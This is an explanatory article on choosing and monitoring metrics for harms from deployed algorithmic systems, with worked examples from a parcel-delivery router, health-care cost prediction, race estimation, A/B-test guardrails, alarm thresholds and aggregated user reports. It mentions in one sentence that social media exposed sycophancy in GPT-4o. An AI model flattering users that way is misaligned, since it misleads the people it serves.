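These answers can expose a weak decision. If the company writes that an outcome is too hard to measure precisely enough for the objective, it should still take a rough measurement four times a year. Another entry covers whose interests the designers have left out of scope, which helps in checking the list of bystanders. The report also lists events that should prompt a review, such as a metric crossing a safety threshold.

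A Reward Report records which metrics an operator chose but gives no method for choosing them. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate it with completed reports for systems such as Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot. These examples show that people can fill in the form, but not that it helps them find harms.

### Whether these methods find more harms

The best evidence comes from the study of *Farsight*, a tool that uses a language model to suggest how people might use an AI feature, whom it might affect and how it might harm them. The 42 participants worked at Google and had experience writing prompts. Twenty-eight of them used both one of two versions of the tool and a document that combined Microsoft's questions for anticipating harm with the 20-category taxonomy. They listed about four more harms on average with the tool than with the document.

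Some of that gain came from accepting the model's suggestions, so a better test is how many harms people could list afterwards without help. Those who had used the tool listed 2.4 or 3.0 more harms than before, depending on the version, while those who had used the document showed almost no change. At first, most participants started from ways the feature could fail technically. After using the full tool, they thought more about people affected indirectly and about harms that lead to other harms.

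It is less clear whether the longer lists were better. Seven raters with experience in responsible AI scored the likelihood and severity of 989 harms, and their scores did not differ significantly between the tool and the document. But the raters barely agreed with each other, so their scores could easily hide a real difference. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

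Participants also disagreed about what counts as harm. The tool suggested that students who did not use a maths-tutoring app might feel left behind, and some participants thought this should not count because those students were not users. An operator should decide what counts as harm before drawing up its list, or the list will depend on who takes part.

Evidence for the safety-engineering methods is weaker. Rismani and colleagues did not ask a second team to study the same software without FMEA or STPA, so it is unclear whether an ordinary discussion of the same length would have produced fewer than their 50 findings. Rismani and colleagues had earlier interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies about their first reactions to the methods. The interviews suggested that the methods could add structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

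Language models can do some of the repetitive work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* reports that they worked through the six-point checklist effectively. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which ran STPA with models from five vendors, found that thoroughness varied more than threefold. In a separate analysis, a model marked none of 156 possible unsafe actions as inapplicable, so a complete table may not be evidence of careful analysis of each entry. An operator that relies on this help should use models from at least two vendors and have someone who knows the work read the results.

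The evidence for RiskLens is also partly circular. The judge, mainly a language model, preferred the tool's choice of incidents to a generic baseline's in 86 percent of comparisons, but a language model had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the tool. The team did check a sample against human judgements.

These studies mostly measure how many harms people list or how relevant a suggestion seems, not whether the harms later happen. A stronger test would give teams only what an operator knew before launch, such as what Boston knew about its school timetable, and count how many predicted the harm that followed. To test a language model this way, researchers would need cases more recent than its training data. For now, the evidence supports using these methods to make the list longer and more varied, but it does not show that they lead to better monitoring.

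### A rule for choosing a set

Systematic methods can produce more candidates than anyone could monitor. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a system with only five components and 20 control actions, which can produce 80 unsafe actions and 320 scenarios for how those actions might cause losses. Monitoring them all would multiply false alarms, which Shen and colleagues warn can overwhelm engineers.

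The obvious approach is to score each metric and take the highest scores. The trouble is that the best two metrics may both detect the same harm. It is better to score whole sets:

Value of a set = the sum, over all harms, of expected loss × the chance that at least one metric in the set detects the harm

The expected loss from a harm is its probability over a fixed period, such as a year, multiplied by its severity. If two metrics detect a harm independently, with probabilities p and q, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

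The table gives invented numbers for the parcel company. The expected losses, in any common unit, are 600 for overwork, 300 for unequal service and 100 for harm from street traffic. Coded complaints are complaints that staff have sorted by subject.

| Metric | Chance of detecting overwork | Unequal service | Street traffic | Value alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed breaks | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 420 |
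| Drivers' injuries | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 360 |
| Lateness by neighbourhood | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 270 |
| Coded complaints | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 300 |

Suppose the company can monitor only two metrics. Missed breaks and injuries have the highest individual values, but together they are worth only 600 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.4) = 528. Missed breaks and lateness together are worth 420 + 270 = 690, even though lateness has the lowest individual value.

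*Greedy selection* finds this pair without comparing every possible set. The operator starts with an empty set, adds the metric that raises the value most, recalculates how much each remaining metric would add, and repeats until every place is filled.

| Place | Gain from missed breaks | Injuries | Lateness | Complaints | Value after choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 420 (chosen) | 360 | 270 | 300 | 420 |
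| Second | – | 108 | 270 (chosen) | 174 | 690 |
| Third | – | 108 (chosen) | – | 93 | 798 |

Greedy selection doesn't always find the best set. If complaints had a 0.45 chance of detecting each harm, they would be worth 450 alone, and greedy selection would pick them first. It would then add missed breaks, for a total of 681, slightly less than the 690 from missed breaks and lateness.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved a limit on this shortfall in 1978. Their result requires that adding a metric never lowers the value, and that a metric never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. Both conditions hold for the value defined here, even if the metrics do not detect harms independently.

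Let B be the value of the best set of k metrics. Adding all k of them to the operator's current set would raise its value to at least B. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each one separately total at least the gap between the current value and B. One of them must therefore close at least 1/k of the gap, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of B, which is always less than 37 percent. Greedy selection therefore achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible value for any number of places, 75 percent for two and about 70 percent for three.

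With four candidates, the company could compare all six pairs. Ten metrics can be chosen from 40 candidates in about 850 million ways, but greedy selection needs only 355 calculations. If some metrics cost much more than others, the operator can compare the gain per pound spent, though the guarantee no longer holds in this simple form.

The formula assigns value to detecting a harm, but detection helps a driver only if someone then acts. It also leaves out harms that nobody listed, which complaints may reveal. Where privacy law allows, the operator can at least keep the raw records for outcomes it does not monitor. Shen and colleagues ask what to log now so that someone can later check for unfair treatment of a group that nobody has yet defined.

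### Finding redundant metrics in past experiments

The calculation assumed that missed breaks and injuries detect overwork independently. The company can check this if it has kept the results of earlier router trials. Suppose it has since learned from interviews that ten past changes overworked drivers. Missed breaks rose after seven of these and injuries after six. If the metrics were independent, at least one of them should have risen after about nine of the ten.

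If at least one of the pair in fact rose after only eight of the ten changes, the pair's chance of detecting overwork is 0.8 instead of 0.88. Injuries then add 60 to the value instead of 108. That is less than the 93 that complaints would add, so complaints should take the third place. Ten changes are too few to settle such a close decision, but they are a better basis for it than a guess.

Often a company will not know which past changes did harm. It can instead compare how the two metrics moved across all its experiments. There are two ways to get this wrong:

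- Comparing people instead of changes. Drivers who miss more breaks may also have more injuries, but a change that gave everyone heavier parcels could raise injuries without affecting breaks.
- Measuring both metrics on the same people. If the test group happens to include many tired drivers, both will look worse by chance. The company can avoid this by measuring breaks in one random half of each group and injuries in the other.

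A redundant metric may still be worth checking occasionally because, as Neth warned, metrics that move together now may stop doing so under optimization pressure. The company could check injuries every quarter and missed breaks every week.

### Guesses, rare disasters and rights

Every number in the example is a guess, and the raters in the Farsight study show that even experienced people may agree little about likelihood and severity. STPA avoids the problem by leaving likelihood out. But an operator with 320 scenarios and money for five metrics still has to choose, and without numbers it will probably choose by instinct.

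Rough guesses can be good enough if large errors in them wouldn't change the choice. With the other numbers unchanged, missed breaks and lateness remain the best pair unless the loss from unequal service, guessed at 300, is below 140, or the loss from street traffic, guessed at 100, is above 420. The third place is much less certain, because complaints should replace injuries if the chance that injuries reveal overwork is below about 0.52, and the guess is 0.6. The company can therefore settle the first two places quickly and spend its time on the third. It could also ask several people to estimate the numbers separately and see whether their estimates lead to the same set.

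Rare, severe harms are a more serious problem. The formula gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100,000 the same weight as a certain loss of 100. The three metrics that greedy selection chose cannot detect harm from street traffic, which could include a child's death. FMEA has a similar weakness. A fatal crash might score 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 3 for detection, which multiply to 30, compared with 432 for missed breaks.

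The rule also permits trades that many people would reject. If the expected loss from unequal service were 100, the best pair would be missed breaks and complaints, and nobody would measure whether Black neighbourhoods got later deliveries. People there could fairly object that they have the same right to equal treatment even if drivers have a bigger problem.

The company might reply that failing to measure a gap is different from causing one, and that regulators with limited staff also have to set priorities. This argument is reasonable for a regulator, but much less convincing from a company that holds the only complete records and whose own router may be causing the gap.

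A *compulsory minimum set* deals with much of both problems. Before calculating anything, the operator lists the harms it must monitor regardless of their expected loss, such as those that could kill someone or violate a legal right. It assigns each harm at least one metric, then fills the remaining places by greedy selection.

If the company must cover unequal service and street traffic and can monitor three metrics, it chooses lateness and complaints first, then adds missed breaks. This set is worth 783, compared with 798 for the unrestricted choice, so requiring coverage of street traffic lowers the value by 15 points, or about 2 percent. If the company could monitor only two metrics, it would have to choose lateness and complaints, which are worth 489 instead of 690, and only complaints would cover overwork, the largest harm. In that case the company should pay for a third metric.

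Each compulsory harm needs a metric with a reasonable chance of revealing it. Complaints have only a 0.3 chance of revealing harm from street traffic. The company could require a chance of at least 0.5 for every compulsory harm. It would then have to find a better metric for traffic harm, such as its insurer's crash reports.

Spotify's required guardrails show that a company can enforce a list of compulsory metrics automatically. The people responsible for delivery costs should not write the parcel company's list, because they have the most to gain from keeping it short. But if every department can add its favourite outcome, the compulsory metrics will fill all the places, and the operator will again be choosing metrics without estimating what each one adds.

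## Measuring the chosen outcomes and setting alarm thresholds

The parcel company has chosen which outcomes to monitor, including missed breaks. To measure missed breaks, it still has to decide what counts as one, whose breaks to count, and over what period. A careless choice can hide the harm the company meant to watch for.

### From an outcome to a number

Suppose drivers used to deliver 100 parcels a shift and had one injury per 1,000 shifts. With a new router they deliver 150 parcels a shift and have 1.2 injuries per 1,000 shifts. Injuries per shift have risen by 20 percent, but injuries per parcel have fallen by 20 percent. Injuries per shift is the better measure, because it reflects the risk a driver takes by going to work and because the router changes the number of parcels.

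Any ratio can mislead when the system changes its denominator. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes a test in which Microsoft moved a block of links higher up the MSN home page. Clicks on the block rose by 74 percent, but views of it rose by 200 percent, so its click-through rate fell by 40 percent, which looked like a failure. The paper recommends always reporting both parts of a ratio as separate counts.

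The population should include people who have left. If the company counts injuries only among current drivers, someone who quits with a bad back disappears from the figures. Agency drivers may also be missing if another firm keeps their records.

The right time window depends on how quickly an effect appears and fades. In a four-week test of Microsoft's Edge browser, a one-time prompt to save a favourite site raised clicks on favourite sites by 2.07 percent, but Dmitriev and colleagues found no significant effect after the visit in which people saw the prompt. A back injury may take months to develop, so the company needs an early signal as well as a late one.

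| Choice | Missed breaks (early signal) | Injuries (late signal) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Share of long shifts without a 30-minute stop | Injuries per 1,000 shifts |
| Population | All drivers, including agency staff | The same, plus anyone who left during the period |
| Time window | One week | The past 12 months, updated every quarter |

An early signal is useful only if it predicts the late one, so the company should periodically check whether router changes that increased missed breaks also led to more injuries.

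### A proxy that failed

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examines software that US health systems use to select patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The software predicts the cost of each patient's care, and health systems treat a high predicted cost as a sign of great need. At the hospital in the study, patients with predicted costs in the top 3 percent qualified automatically.

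The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. The software looked fair when judged by cost. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The two results are compatible because Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and doctors' attitudes all reduce the care Black patients receive. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how ill they were. Removing this bias would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

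An operator that monitored the accuracy of the cost predictions would have missed the problem, even if it had broken the results down by race. The hospital already had better data, including diagnoses, blood pressure readings and blood test results. The researchers used its records to train three new models that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

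| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5 percent | 10.5 percent | 14.1 percent |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2 percent | 13.0 percent | 21.0 percent |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 percent | 14.8 percent | 26.7 percent |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, with a fairly modest loss in the share of costs covered. The software's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. A trial version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the bias by 84 percent.

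A count of illnesses is also a proxy. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, so the real gap could be larger than the measured one. An operator can reduce the risk of such errors by checking each proxy against a measure from a different source. The parcel company might infer breaks from gaps between parcel scans, then ask a sample of drivers whether they were resting during those gaps.

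### Breakdowns by group

Breaking a result down by group works only if the change under test cannot move people from one group to another. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that divided users by whether they had seen a certain kind of link. Visits per user rose in both groups but not overall, because the change had moved some users out of the group that saw the links. These users visited less often than those who stayed in that group but more often than those in the group they joined, so both averages rose. Grouping users by their age or home address at the start of the test would avoid this problem.

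Operators often don't know which group a person belongs to. Only about 6 percent of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity, according to *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024). Members who answer may differ from those who don't, and LinkedIn did not trust statistical corrections for that difference. The law can also prevent operators from collecting data on race or ethnicity. In the US, Regulation B generally bars lenders from doing so for credit other than mortgages, according to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026).

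The usual US substitute is *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG), which estimates race from a person's surname and address using census data:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) ÷ the sum of the same product over all races

Suppose there are only two groups, and 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white. Of every 10,000 Black people in the country, 6 live in a particular neighbourhood, compared with 1 of every 10,000 white people. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white. Someone with that surname who lives there therefore has an estimated 2.4 / (2.4 + 0.6) = 80 percent chance of being Black.

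The formula assumes that surname and place are independent among people of the same race. This is often false, for example where people with Korean surnames cluster in a Korean neighbourhood. The census also tends to undercount minorities, and its surname files omit many of their rarer names, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024).

Even fairly accurate estimates of applicants' race can give the wrong gap in approval rates. Suppose a lender approves 40 percent of its 1,000 Black applicants and 60 percent of its 4,000 white applicants, a true gap of 20 points. The lender's estimates label 200 Black applicants as white and 200 white applicants as Black, so 92 percent of the labels are correct. The measured gap depends on how many of the mislabeled applicants in each group were approved.

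| Who gets the wrong label | Approved, labelled Black | Approved, labelled white | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical members of each group | 44 percent | 59 percent | 15 points |
| White people in poor areas (30 percent approved) and Black people in rich areas (70 percent approved) | 32 percent | 62 percent | 30 points |

Mislabelling people who are typical of their group mixes the two groups and shrinks the measured gap. But BISG uses addresses, so its mistakes often correlate with neighbourhood wealth, which can exaggerate the gap. Xin and colleagues found both mechanisms when they linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance prices by ZIP code.

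One partial remedy is to keep the probabilities, as Upstart's monitor did, instead of giving each person one label. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) adds voter records that show which surnames are common in each place. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) corrects the estimated gap, assuming that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded facts. That assumption would fail if an underwriter reacted to foreign-sounding names. Whatever method it uses, an operator should compare the estimates with people's own answers where it has them, and should not draw strong conclusions from a gap that barely crosses a threshold.

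Some people will object to a company guessing their race at all. LinkedIn's system calculates the probabilities again for each measurement, encrypts them, and keeps only totals for each group. Members can opt out. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) similarly distinguishes classifying a person from measuring a group.

Regulators have accepted such estimates in some settings. The CFPB used them in a 2013 case against the car lender Ally Bank, although critics doubted that the estimates could support large penalties. Colorado's draft insurance testing rules and a New York insurance circular also allow for inferring race when insurers have no direct record of it.

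### An inequality index that needs no groups

An operator can also look for unequal effects without knowing anyone's group. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, describe how LinkedIn did this with the *Atkinson index*, which economists use to compare income distributions. For n people with values x₁ to xₙ, such as visits per week, the index is:

A = 1 − (the mean of x¹⁻ᵉ)^(1/(1−e)) ÷ the mean of x

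The number e, which must not equal 1 in this formula, represents how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. The index is zero when everyone has the same value and rises as values spread out.

Suppose eight people each visit a site once a week. One change doubles everyone's visits, while another raises one person's visits to nine and leaves the other seven people at one. Both changes double the average to two, so an ordinary test of averages would not distinguish between them. With e = 0.5, the index is 0 for the first change. For the second, the mean of the square roots is (7 × 1 + 3) ÷ 8 = 1.25, and its square is 1.5625, so the index is 1 − 1.5625 ÷ 2, or about 0.22. A decision-maker who uses this e would consider the second result only as good as everyone visiting 1.56 times a week.

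LinkedIn's researchers suggest choosing e by asking people about trade-offs. For example, suppose a site expects a million visits a week, 95 percent of them from half of its users. People are asked how many weekly visits they would give up to bring that share down to 70 percent. Someone who would give up at most 250,000 has an e of about 0.5.

In an experiment, LinkedIn calculates the index separately for the people with and without the change, then tests whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. Each month a team reviews the experiments with the largest effects and contacts their owners, who often had not intended any effect on inequality. One change that promoted a particular feature did no harm to the rest of the site on average but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it.

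The index can mislead if an experiment leaves out the least active users. A change that helps moderately active users catch up with the most active ones reduces inequality within the experiment but may widen the gap with everyone outside it, much as Airbnb's pricing tool did. Saint-Jacques and colleagues therefore also estimate the index for the whole site.

A more serious limit is that the index ignores who has which value. If women go from three visits to one while an equal number of men go from one to three, the index does not change. LinkedIn uses it alongside comparisons between known groups. The index also works better for things people want more of, such as pay, than for injuries, where a fall in inequality could mean that more people are getting hurt.

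### Testing for an acceptable decline

An ordinary test checks whether there is good evidence of a difference. If the test is small, failing to find that evidence proves little. Dmitriev and colleagues describe an MSN experiment in which page views rose by 0.5 percent, a meaningful amount for the business. The test could reliably detect only changes of 7.8 percent or more, so the team could learn almost nothing from the lack of a significant change.

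A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the change worsens a metric by at least the non-inferiority margin, and the change passes only if the data make that implausible. Suppose 2 percent of the parcel company's customers complain each month, and the company will accept a rise of less than 0.2 percentage points. It allows a 5 percent chance of passing a change that raises complaints by the full 0.2 points. It also wants 80 percent *power*, which here means an 80 percent chance of passing a change that has no effect. The number of customers needed in each arm is:

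n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 0.842)² ÷ margin²

Here p is the complaint rate, and 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard normal values for a one-sided 5 percent error rate and 80 percent power. With p = 0.02 and a margin of 0.002, n is about 61,000.

The table shows how to read possible results. The plausible range, in percentage points, runs from the lower to the upper one-sided 95 percent limit.

| Customers per arm | Observed rise in complaints | Plausible range | Conclusion |
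|---|---|---|---|
| 61,000 | 0.05 | −0.08 to 0.18 | Passes |
| 61,000 | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | Inconclusive |
| 61,000 | 0.20 | 0.07 to 0.33 | Complaints have risen |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 | Complaints have risen, but by less than the margin |

To get the same assurance about rural customers, who are 5 percent of the total, the company needs 61,000 of them in each arm, or about 1.2 million customers per arm overall. Doubling the margin would cut this to about 300,000, but the company would then tolerate twice as much harm to rural customers as to everyone else. It might be better to run the test for longer or combine the results of several similar changes.

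### Spotify's decision rule

An operator with several metrics needs a rule for combining them. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the one Spotify uses. It recommends launching a change only if:

1. At least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, has significantly improved.
2. Every guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, passes its non-inferiority test.
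3. No success or guardrail metric has significantly deteriorated, and neither has any additional metric that the team checks only for decline, such as the share of users with a crash.
4. No quality test has found a fault in the experiment, such as an unexpected imbalance in the number of users in each arm.

Under the third condition, the last result in the complaints table would block a launch, even though the rise was within the margin. That is sensible if Spotify wants to know about any real decline, but as samples grow, the rule will reject changes for declines too small to matter. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* accepts that the rule will not suit every case, for example when a decision depends partly on something outside the experiment.

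Each added guardrail lowers the chance of a launch, as in the earlier example with ten guardrails. With five independent guardrails at 80 percent power, a harmless change passes all five only 33 percent of the time. For it to pass all five 80 percent of the time, each test needs about 96 percent power. In the complaints example, that higher power raises the required sample from 61,000 to roughly 110,000 per arm.

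Schultzberg and colleagues simulated changes that improved the success metrics and harmed nothing, using five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent. The full rule approved only 26 percent of these changes without a correction, and 86 percent when the deterioration and quality tests were stricter and the other tests had more power.

Success metrics need the more familiar correction for false positives because a useless change can be approved by looking good on any one of them. Guardrails don't need it because a change must pass all of them. A change harmful enough to breach the margin on one guardrail has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that test, and having to pass four others cannot raise its chance of approval.

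### Alarms on a running system

With routine alarms, false alarms accumulate as the company adds metrics. With 20 independent metrics tested at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Testing each metric at 0.25 percent instead lowers that chance to about 5 percent. But the company would then need about 130,000 customers per arm, instead of 61,000, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise of 0.2 points in the complaints metric.

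Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. A single metric tested every week on new data at the 5 percent level has a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Dmitriev and colleagues point out that stopping a test as soon as the result looks significant causes a similar error. A team can decide in advance when to check or use a method designed for continuous checking.

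A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, is one such method. It adds up how far a metric has exceeded its acceptable level, starting from whichever past date gives the largest total, and raises an alarm when that total crosses a limit. Suppose 10 missed breaks per 100 shifts is acceptable and the limit is 7. Over five weeks the company records 9, 11, 12, 12 and 13. The running totals are 0, 1, 3, 5 and 8, so the alarm sounds in week five, although no single week looked alarming. The company can simulate ordinary weeks to find a limit that gives an acceptable rate of false alarms.

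The acceptable rate of false alarms should depend on what an alarm leads to. Several a year are tolerable if the first step is a phone call to a depot manager, but not if it is switching off the router. Some events, such as the death of a driver or pedestrian, should prompt an investigation without any statistical threshold.

### When the system changes its own data

A comparison of figures before and after a launch picks up everything else that changed at the same time, as the Uber audit showed. When people act on a system's predictions, their actions also change the data that the operator uses to judge the system.

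Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose it flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would return. Doctors arrange early follow-up appointments for all 100, which prevents half of the returns. Only 20 patients come back, so the model's success in helping patients makes its share of correct flags seem to drop from 40 to 20 percent.

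A harmful model can also look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It treats only those who a model predicts will live longest, which excludes people with fast-growing tumours, even though those tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

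Invented survival rates show the effect:

| Patients alive after six months | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Before, when everyone had radiotherapy | 80 percent | 60 percent |
| After, when only slow-growing tumours are treated | 80 percent | 40 percent |

The model now separates the two groups more clearly, so a standard measure of its accuracy improves. But of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 who would otherwise have survived six months die within that time. The hospital would need to monitor survival itself, separately for each kind of tumour.

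Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple version of this situation, that if a model's predicted probabilities match the observed rates both before and after doctors start using it, it has changed nobody's outcome. Stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a system is beneficial or even harmless.

### Holdouts and causal methods

The hospital could keep a random tenth of flagged patients as a holdout, as some of the focus-group teams did. If 40 percent of them return, compared with 20 percent of the other flagged patients, the model is still accurate and the follow-up appointments are working. (A holdout kept for a long time can also reveal effects that nobody listed.)

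The hospital can use that tenth to estimate the model's accuracy for all flagged patients by applying *inverse propensity weighting*. This method weights each patient by one divided by their chance of receiving the care they got, so each patient in the holdout counts as ten. The weighting matters most when those chances vary, for instance if the hospital keeps a smaller share of high-risk patients in the holdout.

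If doctors choose who gets an appointment, the hospital can estimate those chances from its records, but it must make two assumptions. Each kind of patient must have some chance of getting either kind of care. The records must also include everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. The first assumption is more likely to fail when a model is accurate and doctors follow it closely. No one can confirm the second from the data alone.

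Feng and colleagues tested several monitoring methods on simulated patients whose risk suddenly changed. A method that did not account for doctors' reactions was sometimes the quickest to raise an alarm and sometimes among the slowest. Randomizing treatment sped up detection in some scenarios but slowed it in others, because it gave some patients different care, leaving less data about the care they would otherwise have had. Checking whether predictions were overconfident for particular groups worked best among the methods that accounted for doctors' reactions. An operator could run a similar simulation of its own system before choosing a method.

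### When randomization is impossible or spills over

In the earlier delivery example, the same riders served both arms of the test, which hid any extra danger to them. One solution is to randomize larger units. The parcel company could give the new router to only some depots, so that each driver works under only one version.

Randomizing whole depots takes much more data than randomizing individual customers, because customers of the same depot share weather, traffic and managers. The usual adjustment multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of customers per depot and r measures how similar they are. With 1,000 customers per depot and an r of only 0.01, the multiplier is about 11. The complaints test would then need about 670,000 customers, or 670 depots, in each arm. A company with 40 depots would have to accept a wider margin.

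It could instead switch each depot between the old and new routers in random weeks. Each depot is then compared with itself, so lasting differences between depots don't affect the comparison. This works for missed breaks, but not for back injuries, which may result from strain in earlier weeks.

If the company cannot randomize, it can introduce the router in stages. Suppose missed breaks rise from 10 to 16 percent of shifts at the first depots to get it, just as the Christmas rush begins, while they rise from 9 to 13 percent at depots still waiting. In a before-and-after comparison, the router would appear to have caused the full 6-point rise. But missed breaks also rose 4 points at the depots without it, so the estimated effect of the router is 2 points. This estimate assumes that both sets of depots would otherwise have followed the same trend. The company should check whether their trends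 matched in earlier months, and should avoid starting with depots that are already struggling.

An *encouragement design* suits a tool that people can choose whether to use. Suppose the router is optional and the company invites a random half of drivers to try it. Sixty percent of invited drivers use it, compared with 20 percent of the others. Invited drivers miss breaks on 12 percent of shifts, compared with 10 percent for the others. The invitation raised use by 40 percentage points and missed breaks by 2, so the router increases missed breaks by about 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 points among drivers who use it because of the invitation. This calculation assumes that the invitation affects breaks only through the router, which would be false if being invited led drivers to skip breaks to impress their managers.

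## Finding unlisted harms, acting on results and revising the set

The parcel company's metrics can detect harm only to outcomes that somebody listed. To find other harms, the company needs reports from people in their own words, auditors who choose their own questions, and a comparison group it can return to when new questions come up. It also needs to decide in advance how it will respond to an alarm.

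### Reports from the people affected

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, recommend an arrangement in which people report specific experiences with one AI system, someone combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to an agreed action. The researchers knew of no such arrangement in mainstream use.

Social media posts are an informal substitute. They helped expose sycophancy in GPT-4o, which affected many kinds of users and produced funny or alarming screenshots. If a fault affects few people and makes a dull post, news of it may never spread.

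Two US government databases show why someone has to read the reports together. The CFPB passes each consumer complaint to the company concerned, which must reply. Academics have found worrying patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from them. By contrast, officials who run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, then investigate. A parcel company that answers every complaint individually could still miss that forty of them describe the same junction.

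### Testing whether one group reports too often

Reports can also reveal that a harm falls mainly on one group. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare each group's share of the reports, m, with its share of everyone who uses the system, p. Their test looks for evidence that:

m > β × p

The factor β allows for some groups complaining more readily than others. A group can be overrepresented because it suffers more harm or because it files more reports per harm, and m/p is the product of the two, each measured relative to the average. If no group files more than b times the average number of reports per harm, a group that passes the test suffers harm at least β/b times as often as average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, that is 1.4 times.

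Reports arrive one at a time, and checking after each one would normally produce many false alarms. Dai and colleagues give two test statistics that avoid this. The simpler one is the number of reports from the group. After t reports, it raises an alarm if that number exceeds:

tβp + C√(2.07t × ln(k(2 + log₂t)²/α))

Here k is the number of groups and α is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. Setting C to ½ guarantees that the actual chance is no higher than α. A smaller value, √(βp(1 − βp)), gives faster alarms but makes the guarantee only approximate.

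The second statistic works like a bet. Suppose a district has 10 percent of the parcel company's customers and β is 2, so the company is looking for evidence that more than 20 percent of complaints come from there. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.8 for each complaint from the district, and multiplies it by 0.8 for each complaint from elsewhere. If exactly 20 percent come from the district, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. The chance that the score ever reaches 200 is then at most 1 in 200. With 20 districts, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10 percent. If half of the complaints come from the district, the score reaches 200 after about 30 complaints. (The general multiplier is 1 + λ(x − βp), where x is 1 for a report from the group and 0 otherwise. The example fixes λ at 1, while the researchers' method adjusts it after each report.)

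The tests were first tried on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, using 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, received by March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, received by May 8. The studies that confirmed the risk to young men came later.

The second trial used real mortgage applications from 2019 but simulated the reports. It had 115 groups, and the harm was being denied a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The table shows the betting test's results when applicants in good financial health were the most likely to report a denial, and when they were the least likely. Relative risk is the actual rate of harm in the first group flagged, compared with the average rate.

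| β | Reports needed, healthy most likely to report | Relative risk | Reports needed, healthy least likely to report | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 | 1.70 | 403 | 1.65 |
| 1.6 | 4,157 | 1.82 | 1,688 | 1.71 |
| 1.8 | 16,425 | 1.98 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test found groups that really were worse off even when most reports came from people who had not suffered the harm. The faster, approximate version of the counting test was less reliable. In one setting, the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. A high β also requires far more reports, so Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low value and raising it later.

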